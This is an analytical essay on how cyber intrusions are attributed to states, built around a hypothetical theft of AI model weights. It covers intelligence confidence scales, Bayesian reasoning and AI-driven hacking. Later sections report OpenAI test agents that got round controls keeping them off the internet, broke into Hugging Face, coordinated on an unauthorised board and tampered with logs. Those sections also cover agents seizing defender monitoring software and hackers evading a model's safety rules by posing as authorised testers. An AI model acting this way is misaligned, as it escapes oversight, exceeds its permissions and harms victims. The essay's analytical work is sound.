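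But many others could have used the same equipment. The FBI reports that QTFY used the system itself and sold access to other operators. It also said that QTFY had customers outside the Chinese government, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*. QTFY's members also bought and sold access to victims' networks on a freelance market. The telecoms company Lumen, which was already tracking the network when it began working with the FBI, calls such a supplier a "quartermaster". An intrusion through QTRouter could therefore be the work of a ministry officer, of QTFY staff carrying out a ministry's order, of the same staff looking for something to sell, or of a private customer.

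The Justice Department's original release named seven federal bodies as "victims", including NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. The department later issued a correction, and the updated story in The Hacker News (2026) calls them "targets" instead. The advisory says the attempt on the Senate in March 2026 failed. It also says the hackers used an exploit against the Federal Reserve and the Justice Department itself in August 2019, but does not give the outcome.

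The hackers got into three Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024. Investigators traced that access to one internet address, and a month later one of the seized domains pointed to the same address. This ties the break-ins quite firmly to QTFY's network. Kapko reports that officials said all the seized domains were involved in these attacks, but that can't be right if, as The Bureau reports, the third was registered only in December 2025. Investigators can tell from a shared address which network the intruders used, but not whether a ministry had asked for the laboratories' data.

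On Healey's scale, the published evidence supports a finding of material assistance and makes direction likely for some of QTFY's work. It is much harder to say which work, because the advisory's timeline lists dates and targets but no clients. The company also had outside customers, which is evidence against treating it as an organ of the state. American prosecutors were able to seize the domains without showing who the hacking was for, because they used a money laundering law that applies to property bought with international payments that promote crimes such as hacking.

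Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, counts three networks of hijacked devices serving Chinese state espionage that American authorities have disrupted since December 2023, and the government has tied two of them to private companies, QTFY and Integrity Technology Group of Beijing. Integrity's network had taken over more than 200,000 devices, according to the Justice Department.

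Such networks weaken the best clue in the hypothetical theft, the reused servers. If the servers were part of something like QTRouter, the foreign intelligence service might have been one subscriber among many. Investigators would then want to know who was renting the connection in the weeks when the weights were taken. The timing of any payment could also help. A payment before the theft suggests that someone ordered it, while a payment shortly afterwards is more likely to mean that someone bought the weights once they had been stolen.

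### Motive as evidence

When documents don't show who hired the hackers, analysts may ask which governments had a reason to hire them. Canfil, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, argues that they should ask this before they look at the forensics. He thinks analysts who start from motive and technical evidence tend to accuse innocent governments, because so many states have the motive and the means. They could shorten the list of suspects by working out which states would gain from delegating an attack.

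In Canfil's model, a government weighs how closely the hackers share its aims, how much help they would need to reach the target, and how much it would gain from the attack compared with what it would lose if caught. Hackers who are both skilled and sympathetic are the best choice, since the government may only have to refrain from prosecuting them. Unskilled hackers need money, tools and guidance, each of which makes the government easier to link to the attack. For a well-defended target, hackers may need so much help that the government does better to use its own people. Canfil concludes that conditions favor delegation less often than people suppose, and that the case against a state is stronger when those conditions coincide with the forensic evidence.

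This is a reasonable way to decide where to look first. An accusation is more credible if it fits the accused state's incentives. But incentives show at most that a state would have been willing to hire someone, and a willing state may have had nothing to do with the attack. Canfil concedes that the value a government places on a political aim is hard to quantify and largely subjective. Analysts who suspect a state have usually considered its motives already, so treating those motives as further evidence risks counting them twice. And anyone planting a false flag would choose to frame a state with an obvious motive.

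The Chinese contractors also cast doubt on Canfil's model. He assumes that a capable state's own agencies are better at hacking than outsiders, so the state must have some other reason to delegate, chiefly deniability. But QTFY seems to have offered its clients a way to save money. It had a scanning system, a store of exploits and a ready-made network for hiding traffic, which several clients could share for less than it would cost each to build its own. A state may hire contractors for the same reasons companies do, even when it employs plenty of hackers. If so, delegation is more common than his model predicts.

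Motive would do little to identify who stole a frontier model, because any of the suspects would want one. If the developer's defences were excellent, Canfil's reasoning about hard targets would point to a state's own officers. But at the security levels that outside reviewers reported for OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, a competent contractor might manage the theft without much help.

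## How certainty is measured and stated

One analyst might say that a foreign intelligence service "probably" took the weights when they are nearly certain, and another when the service seems only slightly more likely than the contractor to have done it. Officials need to know which is meant. Intelligence agencies try to prevent such misunderstandings by giving each judgement a probability of being true and a confidence level (low, moderate or high), which rates the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement.

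Suppose two analysts each estimate a 70% chance that the service took the weights. The first has months of intercepted messages, payment records and server logs, some of which point to a criminal gang. The second has only one remark from an informant. The first analyst has better grounds for her estimate. One more intercepted message would hardly change it, while the second analyst would have to abandon his if the informant turned out to be lying.

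### The official scales

American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. To express a probability in words, analysts must choose from a fixed list, with two terms for each of seven ranges. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

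| American terms | Range | Nearest British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
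| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American ranges share endpoints, so a judgement at exactly 80% could be "likely" or "very likely". The British ranges have gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chances are exactly even has no term to use. Allies who draft an accusation together could run into a bigger problem, because a British "realistic possibility" includes some chances that American analysts would call "unlikely" and others they would call "roughly even".

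The UK government prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. But a range of figures would also avoid false precision, and an official without the table may take "likely" to mean a very different probability from the one intended. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency tried figures in 1976, according to a study by the National Intelligence University (2024), an American government college for intelligence staff. The agency's analysts gave a percentage for the probability and a letter for their confidence in the sources, but the agency later dropped the experiment.

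It seems reasonable to give a probability that a foreign service took the weights, even though the theft has already happened or not, because the probability describes what the analyst knows. A doctor can reasonably put the chance that a patient already has an illness at 70%. *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* (2024), by Garzoni, who used to direct incident response in the FBI's Cyber Division, reports a lot of debate about whether terms for estimating future events suit attribution. The Yardstick that British analysts use explicitly covers events that have already occurred.

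### What low, moderate and high mean

ODNI's directive lets analysts use confidence levels but does not define them. It mentions only possible bases for confidence, such as the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. A National Intelligence University study found that agencies used different criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, and whether someone might be deceiving them. The study also noted that analysts appeared to default to "moderate" in most products. An official would learn very little from a rating chosen that way.

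ODNI was more specific about hacking in *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which it issued in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises its criteria, and Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, quote them:

| Confidence | What the evidence must look like |
|---|---|
| High | Beyond a reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative |
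| Moderate | Clear and convincing, with only circumstantial cases for alternatives |
| Low | More than half points one way, but there are significant gaps |

These criteria closely resemble the three standards of proof in American courts, which Garzoni lists as preponderance of evidence, clear and convincing proof, and beyond a reasonable doubt. But a standard of proof concerns how strongly the evidence favours a conclusion, which is very close to the conclusion's probability. The analyst with months of intercepts could have high confidence, in the ordinary sense, that the chance is 70%, but under the guide she could not claim high confidence in the attribution, because the criminal gang is still a reasonable alternative. An official who reads "high confidence" therefore needs to know which meaning the analysts intended.

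The British criteria keep the two ideas further apart. Analysts rate the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. For a stolen model, this explanation might be more useful than the rating, because an official who learns that the main doubt is who was renting a server in March can ask someone to find out.

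Probability and confidence are easy to confuse, even when well defined. Senior American officials complained about assessments that mixed them, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to state them separately. The 2015 directive therefore forbids giving a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A report on the hypothetical theft might read: "A foreign intelligence service is likely to have received the weights. We have low confidence in this judgement because other customers may have been using the same servers."

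The two ratings are not entirely independent, however, because analysts with poor evidence should not be nearly certain. The National Intelligence University says it would be nonsensical to judge, with low confidence, that the imaginary country of Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour.

### One judgement, two confidence levels

The American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election shows that agencies can agree on a judgement but differ in their confidence in it. The CIA, the FBI and the NSA drafted the assessment together, and a declassified version came out in January 2017 with a short explanation of their methods, ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017). ODNI explained that an attribution is usually a series of judgements about whether an incident was isolated, who probably carried it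 out, what the motive may have been, and whether a foreign government ordered or led it.

The agencies gave separate confidence levels for several of these judgements. They had high confidence that the GRU had given WikiLeaks material stolen from the Democratic Party, that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign, and that he and his government had developed a clear preference for Donald Trump. All three agencies also agreed that Putin and his government had "aspired" to help Trump's chances by discrediting Hillary Clinton. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in that judgement, but the NSA had only moderate confidence.

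The NSA accepted the judgement but rated the grounds for it less highly. The declassified version doesn't explain why, and it leaves out much of the intelligence that might. One possible reason is that the judgement concerned what Putin hoped for, which server logs don't record. ODNI acknowledged that some judgements about Kremlin preferences drew on the behaviour of loyal politicians, state media and pro-Kremlin social media accounts. *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's later review of the assessment, has a separate section on the debate over this confidence level.

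The assessment's main judgements also lack a probability. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* criticises similar wording in an American intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. It argues that the agencies should not have written "we assess" about things they knew for certain, and should have stated how likely the rest were. The 2017 assessment shows that the agencies thought highly of their evidence that Putin ordered the campaign, but not whether they put the chance at 85% or 99%. It also says the GRU "probably" began its operations against the election by March 2016, but gives no confidence level for that judgement.

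### How clues add up

The official scales give analysts words for a probability but no way of working one out. Analysts rarely calculate one formally, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much several clues together ought to count. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the clue = odds before it × (chance of the clue if state X did it ÷ chance of the clue if someone else did)

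The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose investigators of the stolen model start with even odds that state X was responsible, then find three clues familiar from X's earlier espionage: a server, a piece of code and a way of packing files. Suppose also that each clue would turn up 80% of the time if X were the thief and 20% of the time if someone else were. Each clue then has a likelihood ratio of 4.

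If the clues are independent, investigators can multiply the ratios. The odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. On the American scale, X is almost certainly responsible.

Now suppose all three clues come from one toolkit that other groups can copy or buy. Anyone who uses the toolkit leaves all three, so after finding the first clue, investigators should expect the other two whoever the thief was. The second and third clues therefore have a ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. The investigators' report lists the same three clues as before, but there is a one in five chance that X is innocent.

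Imitation also weakens clues, because it makes them more likely to appear when X is innocent. Suppose the clues are independent again, but so many other groups imitate X that each clue would appear about 53% of the time even if X were innocent. Each ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. The three ratios multiply to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%, so three easily imitated clues together are slightly weaker evidence than one clue with a ratio of 4.

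| What investigators assume | Odds that X did it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent clues | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| Probably independent, with a one in ten chance of a shared toolkit | About 20 to 1 | 95% |
| One toolkit explains all three | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Independent, but easy to imitate | About 3.4 to 1 | 77% |

The second row is perhaps the most worrying. All three clues would turn up together about 54% of the time if X were the thief and about 2.7% of the time if someone else were. Most of that 2.7% comes from the possibility of a shared toolkit. Even a small doubt about whether the clues are independent therefore cuts the odds that X is the thief by more than two thirds. An analyst who reports 98% but doesn't know where the toolkit came from should use the confidence level to show that the figure depends on an assumption nobody has checked.

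The starting odds also matter. Even odds mean that X is as likely a culprit as all the other suspects combined, which is a lot to assume about a theft that many states, gangs and employees might want to commit. If investigators start at 4 to 1 against X, three clues still bring them to 94% if the clues are independent, but only to 50% if all three reflect a shared toolkit.

The likelihood ratios are guesses, and a bad guess can do serious harm when a clever forger has planted the evidence. The Rich header in Olympic Destroyer seemed to have an enormous ratio, but it stopped being evidence against Lazarus once Kaspersky's researchers worked out that someone had pasted it in.

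Even a strong result may cover only one step of an attribution. Suppose investigators are 95% sure which group took the weights, 90% sure that the group works for a particular ministry, and 70% sure that the ministry ordered this theft, with each figure assuming the earlier steps are right. The chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 60%, so an "almost certain", a "very likely" and a "likely" combine into a much weaker "likely". That is a good reason to state confidence in each step separately, as the agencies partly did in 2017, because a single "high confidence" for the whole accusation might describe only the first step.

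### What governments tell the public

Governments rarely state a level of confidence or likelihood when they accuse another state. Rupp and Paulus examined 164 official attributions by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan, and only a few included one. Japan once said it was "highly likely" that the Chinese government was behind the hacking group APT40. Germany has used such terms to describe the link between a group and a state's intelligence services. American agencies have used them to describe who carried out an operation, what tools the intruders used, and whether the operation was still going on.

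Australia used verbs such as "confirm" and "assess" rather than explicit confidence levels, although its former cyber ambassador Tobias Feakin indicated that it aimed to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt before going public. The first American statement on the 2016 election hacking, issued that October, was similarly vague. According to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, it described the intelligence agencies as "confident" that the Russian government was responsible but provided no supporting evidence.

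Governments may leave out their doubts partly because the accused state will quote them. At a conference in Rome in September 2018, a Russian representative complained that some countries ignored the presumption of innocence and named a guilty party "on the principle of 'highly likely'". Posa replied in *Toward attribution beyond a reasonable doubt* that this was wrong about the recent American indictments. But the complaint would have had some force against a government that stated only a likelihood and published no evidence. Rupp and Paulus still see an advantage in stating the likelihood, since doing so may show other states and the public that a government makes accusations carefully.

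Officials can also sound much surer in conversation than their analysts are allowed to be in writing. According to SC Magazine, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that when the White House publicly names a culprit, as it did for the Sony Pictures and NotPetya attacks, "that's 100 percent". Neither official scale goes that high. Joyce also acknowledged how hard it is to be completely confident about an attribution, so he may have meant only that the White House waits until its agencies agree before naming anyone.

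### How often the judgements prove right

An agency is well calibrated if the things it calls 80% likely turn out to be true about 80% of the time. Checking this for attributions would require a long list of past judgements, each with its probability, and a reliable way of finding out who was responsible. Neither exists for public attributions, because governments seldom publish the probability and accused states usually deny responsibility whether or not they are guilty.

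ODNI requires American intelligence agencies to evaluate their own analysis regularly, but its standards for these reviews mostly concern sourcing, reasoning and presentation, with accuracy as only one item. The National Intelligence University examined years of revised guidance on confidence levels and found that it had failed to show that the levels accurately reflect how uncertain a judgement is. This finding concerns intelligence in general, but attribution relies on the same levels and often on the same analysts.

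Confidence can be misplaced. The best-known example is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which included confidence levels without explaining them. A later search for the weapons did not find them. The security company Sophos warns in its *Confidence assessment* that even its high-confidence judgements "might be wrong".

The 2017 assessment has had more scrutiny than most. In 2018 an American grand jury indicted twelve Russian intelligence officers over hacking related to the election. The indictment fits the assessment, but it is another accusation from the same country. *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), which CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered, was a more informative check. It focused on the disputed claim that Putin "aspired" to help Trump. According to The Japan Times, the reviewers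 criticised the procedures but called the assessment defensible and found no reason to retract the claim.

The reviewers worked for an administration whose president had called Russian interference "a total hoax", so they had little incentive to be lenient. But they examined how analysts had reached their conclusion and had no new way of finding out what Putin wanted, so their review is better evidence that the reasoning was sound than that the conclusion was right.

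Joyce's claim about White House attributions could still be close to the truth. If governments publish only their strongest cases, those should be right more often than the ones they keep private. But that record would be a poor guide to how reliable an attribution would be after the theft of a model, because the victim might have to name a suspect within days, using evidence it would normally spend months developing.

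## How AI changes the evidence left by intruders

Much of the evidence against APT1 came from its operators' habits, such as keeping the same nicknames for years. An AI agent, a language model set up to carry out a long task on its own, has no such habits, and its operator can tell it to copy someone else's. If an agent had stolen the weights in the hypothetical, investigators would have to ask whether a familiar pattern was genuine, and even whether anyone had intended the theft.

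### Imitating a known group

MITRE, an American research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques with a page for each known group listing the techniques it has used. Analysts compare new intrusions with these pages, but an impostor can read them too. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent could follow these group pages.

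The researchers turned five groups' pages into instructions for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and let it attack two practice networks. One resembled a technology company's network and had about 20 machines. The other, which they call the military network, covered a healthcare provider and a government agency and had about 15 machines behind internal barriers. A second AI agent defended each network after half an hour to prepare. The defender was also Opus 4.6 in half the runs and a much smaller model in the rest. Five groups, two networks and two defenders made 20 experiments of about six hours each.

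The attacker broke into the company network in all ten runs. On the military network it never won, because the barriers kept it at the edge. (It did take two machines there in one run, but only after the defender's session had ended.) These are the results for the company network:

| Group imitated | Country usually blamed | Machines taken, Opus 4.6 defending | Machines taken, smaller model defending | Techniques that appear in the group's profile |
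|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | Russia | 6 | 12 | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| APT29 | Russia | 3 | 6 | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| APT41 | China | 4 | 11 | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| APT44 (Sandworm) | Russia | 2 | 10 | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 8 | 10 | 21 of 38 (55%) |

The last column shows precision, the study's measure of imitation. From these figures, Balassone and colleagues argue that individuals can now pass for a state's hackers and that false flags no longer require special skill.

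The figures prove less than that. Any intruder who scans a network and guesses passwords will match the profiles of many groups, including all five here. The percentages also compare each run only with the group it was supposed to imitate. They don't show how well the "Lazarus" runs matched APT28's page, and if those runs matched both pages equally well, they would not point to either group.

The agents also used only 4% to 34% of each group's listed techniques that could have worked on the practice networks. None gained access by phishing, used custom malware, encrypted its communications with the outside or removed traces of its activity, although some of the real groups are known for such care. Balassone and colleagues concede in their discussion that the agents' traces bore little resemblance to those of the assigned groups, and call the imitation "too generic". That is hard to reconcile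 with their claim elsewhere that defenders could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups.

The study measured how far the agents got, how closely they matched a profile and how soon the defender noticed them, but nobody had to name the attacker. Investigators of a real theft would look at much more evidence. Mandiant's case against APT1 rested largely on addresses and registrations, and the FBI's case against QTFY partly on payment records. An agent working from a public web page can reproduce what is on the page, but that doesn't give it control of a server that Lazarus has used, or let it plant an incriminating conversation on a phone line that the NSA is tapping.

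A copied profile probably wouldn't deceive a well-equipped intelligence service for long. It might deceive the victim company for a week, though, because its staff will have little evidence beyond logs of the intruder's behaviour. Even if nobody has attempted such imitation, a genuine match with APT28 is weaker evidence once everyone knows that an agent can follow APT28's page.

The study has other weaknesses. It used only one attacking model, which also turned the logs into reports and matched the techniques to the catalogue, although a human supervisor then checked its work. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with independently built agent software, and the imitations of APT28 and APT29 scored in the same range, but they have not tried this with the other three groups. They declare no competing interests, yet several work for companies with a stake in the subject. Alias Robotics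 made the smaller defending model and supplies it to governments, and CYBER RANGES provided the practice networks. These ties are a reason to treat the subtitle, "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution", with caution, though not to doubt the technique counts.

### When intruders look alike

In the same study, a more convincing result was that the agents behaved alike. All 20 runs opened with the same scanning and password guessing, whichever group the agent was imitating. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the agent took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to control other machines. None of the five profiles mentions this tactic. An analyst could not tell from this behavior which group to suspect.

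Signs of the same thing have appeared outside the laboratory. The security company Trend Micro found two campaigns in Latin America in which hackers used AI agents against governments and financial organisations. The groups were probably separate, but their tactics were strikingly similar. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying in November that agents in recent incidents had exploited known weaknesses with common tools, and that the real change was how quickly, persistently and cheaply attackers could work.

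Clustering intrusions by behaviour depends on groups working differently, so it becomes less reliable when they use the same AI agents. If a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service both download the same agent software, an analyst may put the gang's intrusions and the service's espionage into one cluster and blame the service for all of them.

The choice of target may also become a weaker clue to who is responsible. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who sent an agent a single instruction over Telegram and left it to work. The agent surveyed widely used software, assessed how easy each product would be to attack, and chose its targets. If a similar agent found and stole a frontier model, analysts who reasoned from motive would look for a government that wanted the model, even though the agent's operator hadn't asked for it.

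But agents also make mistakes. The one in this case accidentally exposed its files to the internet, which gave researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an unusually full view of the operation. They identified the underlying model as DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and saw how the hacker had customised the software around it.

Agents may reveal more about an operation than human hackers do. A human hacker keeps most of the plan in his head, but an agent needs written instructions and often records its reasoning and failed attempts as it works. Investigators who obtain those files might find the order itself, with a date and a target. In the QTFY case, the published evidence showed who built the tools but seldom who had asked for a particular break-in. An agent's instructions could provide that missing information.

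### Using AI to investigate

Agents also produce far more evidence than people can easily read. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that the company counted 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere. Hugging Face used AI to detect and reconstruct the intrusion. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety rules blocked the analysis of malware. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines to keep the evidence inside the company. A government preparing to accuse China might hesitate to cite a Chinese model's analysis, so it would do well to have a non-Chinese model ready.

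Reconstructing an intrusion is easier than naming the intruder. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system that tries to identify the group responsible. The system takes a summary of an intrusion, looks for similar cases in a library of 2,199 threat reports, and asks a language model to name the group and explain why. Rani and Shukla tested it on 30 reports published after the models' training data ended.

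| Model | Right group, first guess | Right group, two guesses | Right country, first guess | Right country, two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 73% | 87% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 67% | 83% | 100% |

That is impressive for a choice among more than 150 groups, but the test was lenient. A model got credit if any of its three attempts was correct. The summaries came from finished reports, so human analysts had already separated the relevant evidence from the noise. The "right" answer was whatever the report had concluded, so if a false flag had misled a security company, a model that repeated the company's mistake would have been marked correct. The sample was also small. A 63% score on 30 reports means 19 correct answers, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 78%. These models date from 2024, and today's would very likely score higher,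 but testing them would still require a more reliable set of correct answers.

Sometimes the system confused two groups from the same country. It mistook APT28 for APT29, both Russian, and Lazarus for Kimsuky, both North Korean. A foreign ministry might be able to accept such a mistake, but a prosecutor couldn't. The mistakes also came with good explanations. Rani and Shukla had GPT-4o grade the system's explanations, which averaged 8.9 out of 10 for fluency and 8.6 for informativeness, but it didn't grade them for correctness.

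*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5, on a wider set of tasks. The best model correctly linked activity to a known group 89% of the time. No model scored above 0.68 at spotting false flags, on a scale where 1 means catching every false flag without a false alarm. The researchers found that models mistook widely available tools for one group's signature, gave unstable answers when sources contradicted each other, and struggled with threats unlike those they had seen.

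These scores are worrying in light of the experiments on imitation. Language models are best at matching an intrusion to a known profile, but an AI impostor can copy a public profile more easily than any other evidence. An agency that relied on one model to identify an intrusion carried out by another might quickly get a well-written answer that is wrong.

Balassone and colleagues cite earlier work by Mezzi and others, who found that language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions, particularly when they had few labelled examples to learn from. The theft of a frontier model would have hardly any precedents, so there would be few examples to learn from. Analysts could give a language model the same evidence several times to see whether its answer changed. They should not report its stated confidence to a minister as though it were an analyst's confidence level.

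### What the AI company can see

An intruder who uses a commercial AI model sends every request to the company that runs it, so that company may know more about the intrusion than the victim does. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a largely automated hacking operation, which its researchers linked to the Chinese government (Taipei Times, 2025). The hackers were using Anthropic's model, Claude, so the company could study their accounts as well as the damage.

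Such accounts can contain names, payment details, network addresses, times of use and the text of the instructions. The victim sees only what happened on its own network, while the AI company can see everyone the customer attacked and the plans that failed. Investigators can then group intrusions by the account that launched them rather than by resemblance, which helps when agents all behave alike. The instructions may also show how much of the work people did. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that people still did a significant amount in the Anthropic case.

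However, the customer named on an account may have lied about who he is. The NCSC notes that attackers also buy access from illegal resellers, in which case the account belongs to the reseller. Even if the name is correct, investigators still have to find out who hired that person or company, as with QTFY. To link the account to a government, an AI company would need other evidence, such as payments from a ministry or a target list that only one intelligence service would want.

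Outsiders also have trouble checking such an attribution, because the records contain customers' private data. The company has its own interests as well. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of copying its models, so if it also supplied the records in a case against China, Beijing would call it a party to the dispute. A government could address this by having its own investigators examine the accounts, as the FBI did when it obtained search warrants for QTFY's Google accounts.

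None of this helps if the intruder uses a model with openly downloadable weights. He can remove its restrictions and run it on his own computers, where no outside company sees his requests or can cut off his access. If he rents the computers, he may still leave a bill that investigators can trace, but it will not show what he asked the model to do.

Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. Lee (2026) points out in the opinion article *Dark models* that, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind them do not report criminal misuse. He also cites the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, which observed that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after handing work to DeepSeek and other open models. If that is right, the best new source of evidence will often be missing in cases involving the groups Western governments suspect most.

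### The intrusion in Taiwan

Investigators faced this problem in July 2026, when hackers used AI agents against Taiwanese government systems. Over four days, up to eight agents at a time mapped 21 systems, broke into 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records, according to CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). They then probed the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

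Dream, an Israeli security company, discovered the operation through an online archive of 1,395 files. The files showed that the hackers had used Hermes and OpenClaw, two free programs that let a language model carry out multi-step tasks. The researchers could not determine which model the hackers had used (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The hackers had got past the model's safety rules by presenting the attack as an authorised security test.

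Investigators did not know which model the intruders had used, which left them worse off than if they had known it was open. The same free software could also have been running a commercial model, so some AI company may have a complete record of the operation without realising it, and nobody knows which company to ask.

The remaining evidence of the hackers' identity was mostly linguistic. The operators' notes were in Simplified Chinese, and experts told CNN that this made a link to China highly probable, though the instigator could be public or private. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck was more careful in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*. He said the stolen files were in Traditional Chinese only because Taiwanese government files are. He thought the evidence pointed to an operator who worked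 in mainland Chinese and chose targets that would interest Beijing, but it did not identify a group or show that a state had directed the attack.

Language was already easy to fake, and language models make it easier, since an operator can have one keep all its notes in good Simplified Chinese. Forgery is less likely here, though, because a forger would have had to expect someone to find the 160-megabyte archive, which an Israeli company came across by chance.

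Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Dream published no file fingerprints or server addresses. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Dream also declined to share its data with Reuters. Taiwan's digital ministry said it had fully investigated the sources of the attack but described them only as overseas, though it may well know more. The ministry also described a mixture of manual work and AI agents, which sounds less autonomous than the operation Dream described. Cris Thomas, a security researcher at Semgrep, told Reuters that somebody still had to choose whom to attack and give the order. If so, investigators can still look for that person, although the victim's logs may contain very little evidence of them.

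### When no government is involved

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion carried out from start to finish by an autonomous agent system rather than a person. The company did not know whose system it was. OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to Tom's Hardware.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve the test. OpenAI described their actions as unintended. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety group, to investigate at OpenAI over six days. Their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*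 (2026), describes agents that coordinated the attack for several days on an unauthorised message board.

Suppose Hugging Face's investigators had needed to name a culprit before OpenAI came forward. The intruder was skilled, persistent and well resourced. Thomas Wolf, the company's co-founder, noticed that it was browsing cybersecurity data and not looking for anything a human thief could sell. This would have made a criminal gang less likely and fitted a foreign intelligence service. Even careful analysts could have ruled out gangs and insiders and then wrongly accused a state.

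When a model is stolen, investigators should consider from the start that an AI agent may have acted without anyone's orders. The agent could belong to the victim, a rival lab or a university. There are too few known incidents to estimate how likely this is, but the victim can check its own agents within hours and ask other American labs what they were testing the week of the theft.

In the hypothetical, the servers from earlier espionage would be fairly strong evidence against an accident, since a stray test agent would have no obvious reason to use them. The small encrypted pieces are weaker evidence than they look. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, so concealment does not prove that a person was hiding something, and an AI company's own records may need checking too.

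An accident at a private lab would not normally count as an act of the state under the law of state responsibility, so it would give the victim no grounds for countermeasures. If the AI agents belonged to a foreign military unit, the state would presumably be responsible for them, as it is for officers who exceed their orders. But a government that had ordered the theft could claim that its agents had acted on their own, and that excuse has been harder to dismiss since July 2026. The victim could test the claim by asking for the agents' logs and the stolen copy, which a government that had made an honest mistake would have some reason to hand over.

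## Showing that a rival's model came from a stolen or copied one

When investigators can't trace the theft through the victim's logs, they can examine the suspect's model instead. Suppose that eight months after the hypothetical theft, a company in the suspected country releases a model that solves problems in much the same way as the stolen one. The victim still has its own weights and can put as many questions to the new model as it likes, so it might be able to show that the new model came from the stolen one without finding out whose servers received the files.

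Resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying, because developers train on much of the same public text. That text now includes many AI-written answers, and a model trained on enough of them may identify itself as ChatGPT even if it wasn't copied from ChatGPT. Investigators need a similarity that separate training would almost never produce.

### Comparing weights

A model's weights are set to random numbers before training. If two developers train the same design on the same data from different random numbers, the models may behave alike, but their weights will not correspond. If a thief trains a stolen model further, most of its weights change only slightly. Anyone with both models' weights can therefore measure how closely they match and how often a match that close would occur by chance.

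*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 downloadable models and correctly identified every related pair. A thief can defeat the simplest comparisons by reordering the units inside a model, which scrambles the weights without changing the model's answers. The paper therefore adds a second test that matches units by how they respond to the same text. This test still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but it gives no exact error rate.

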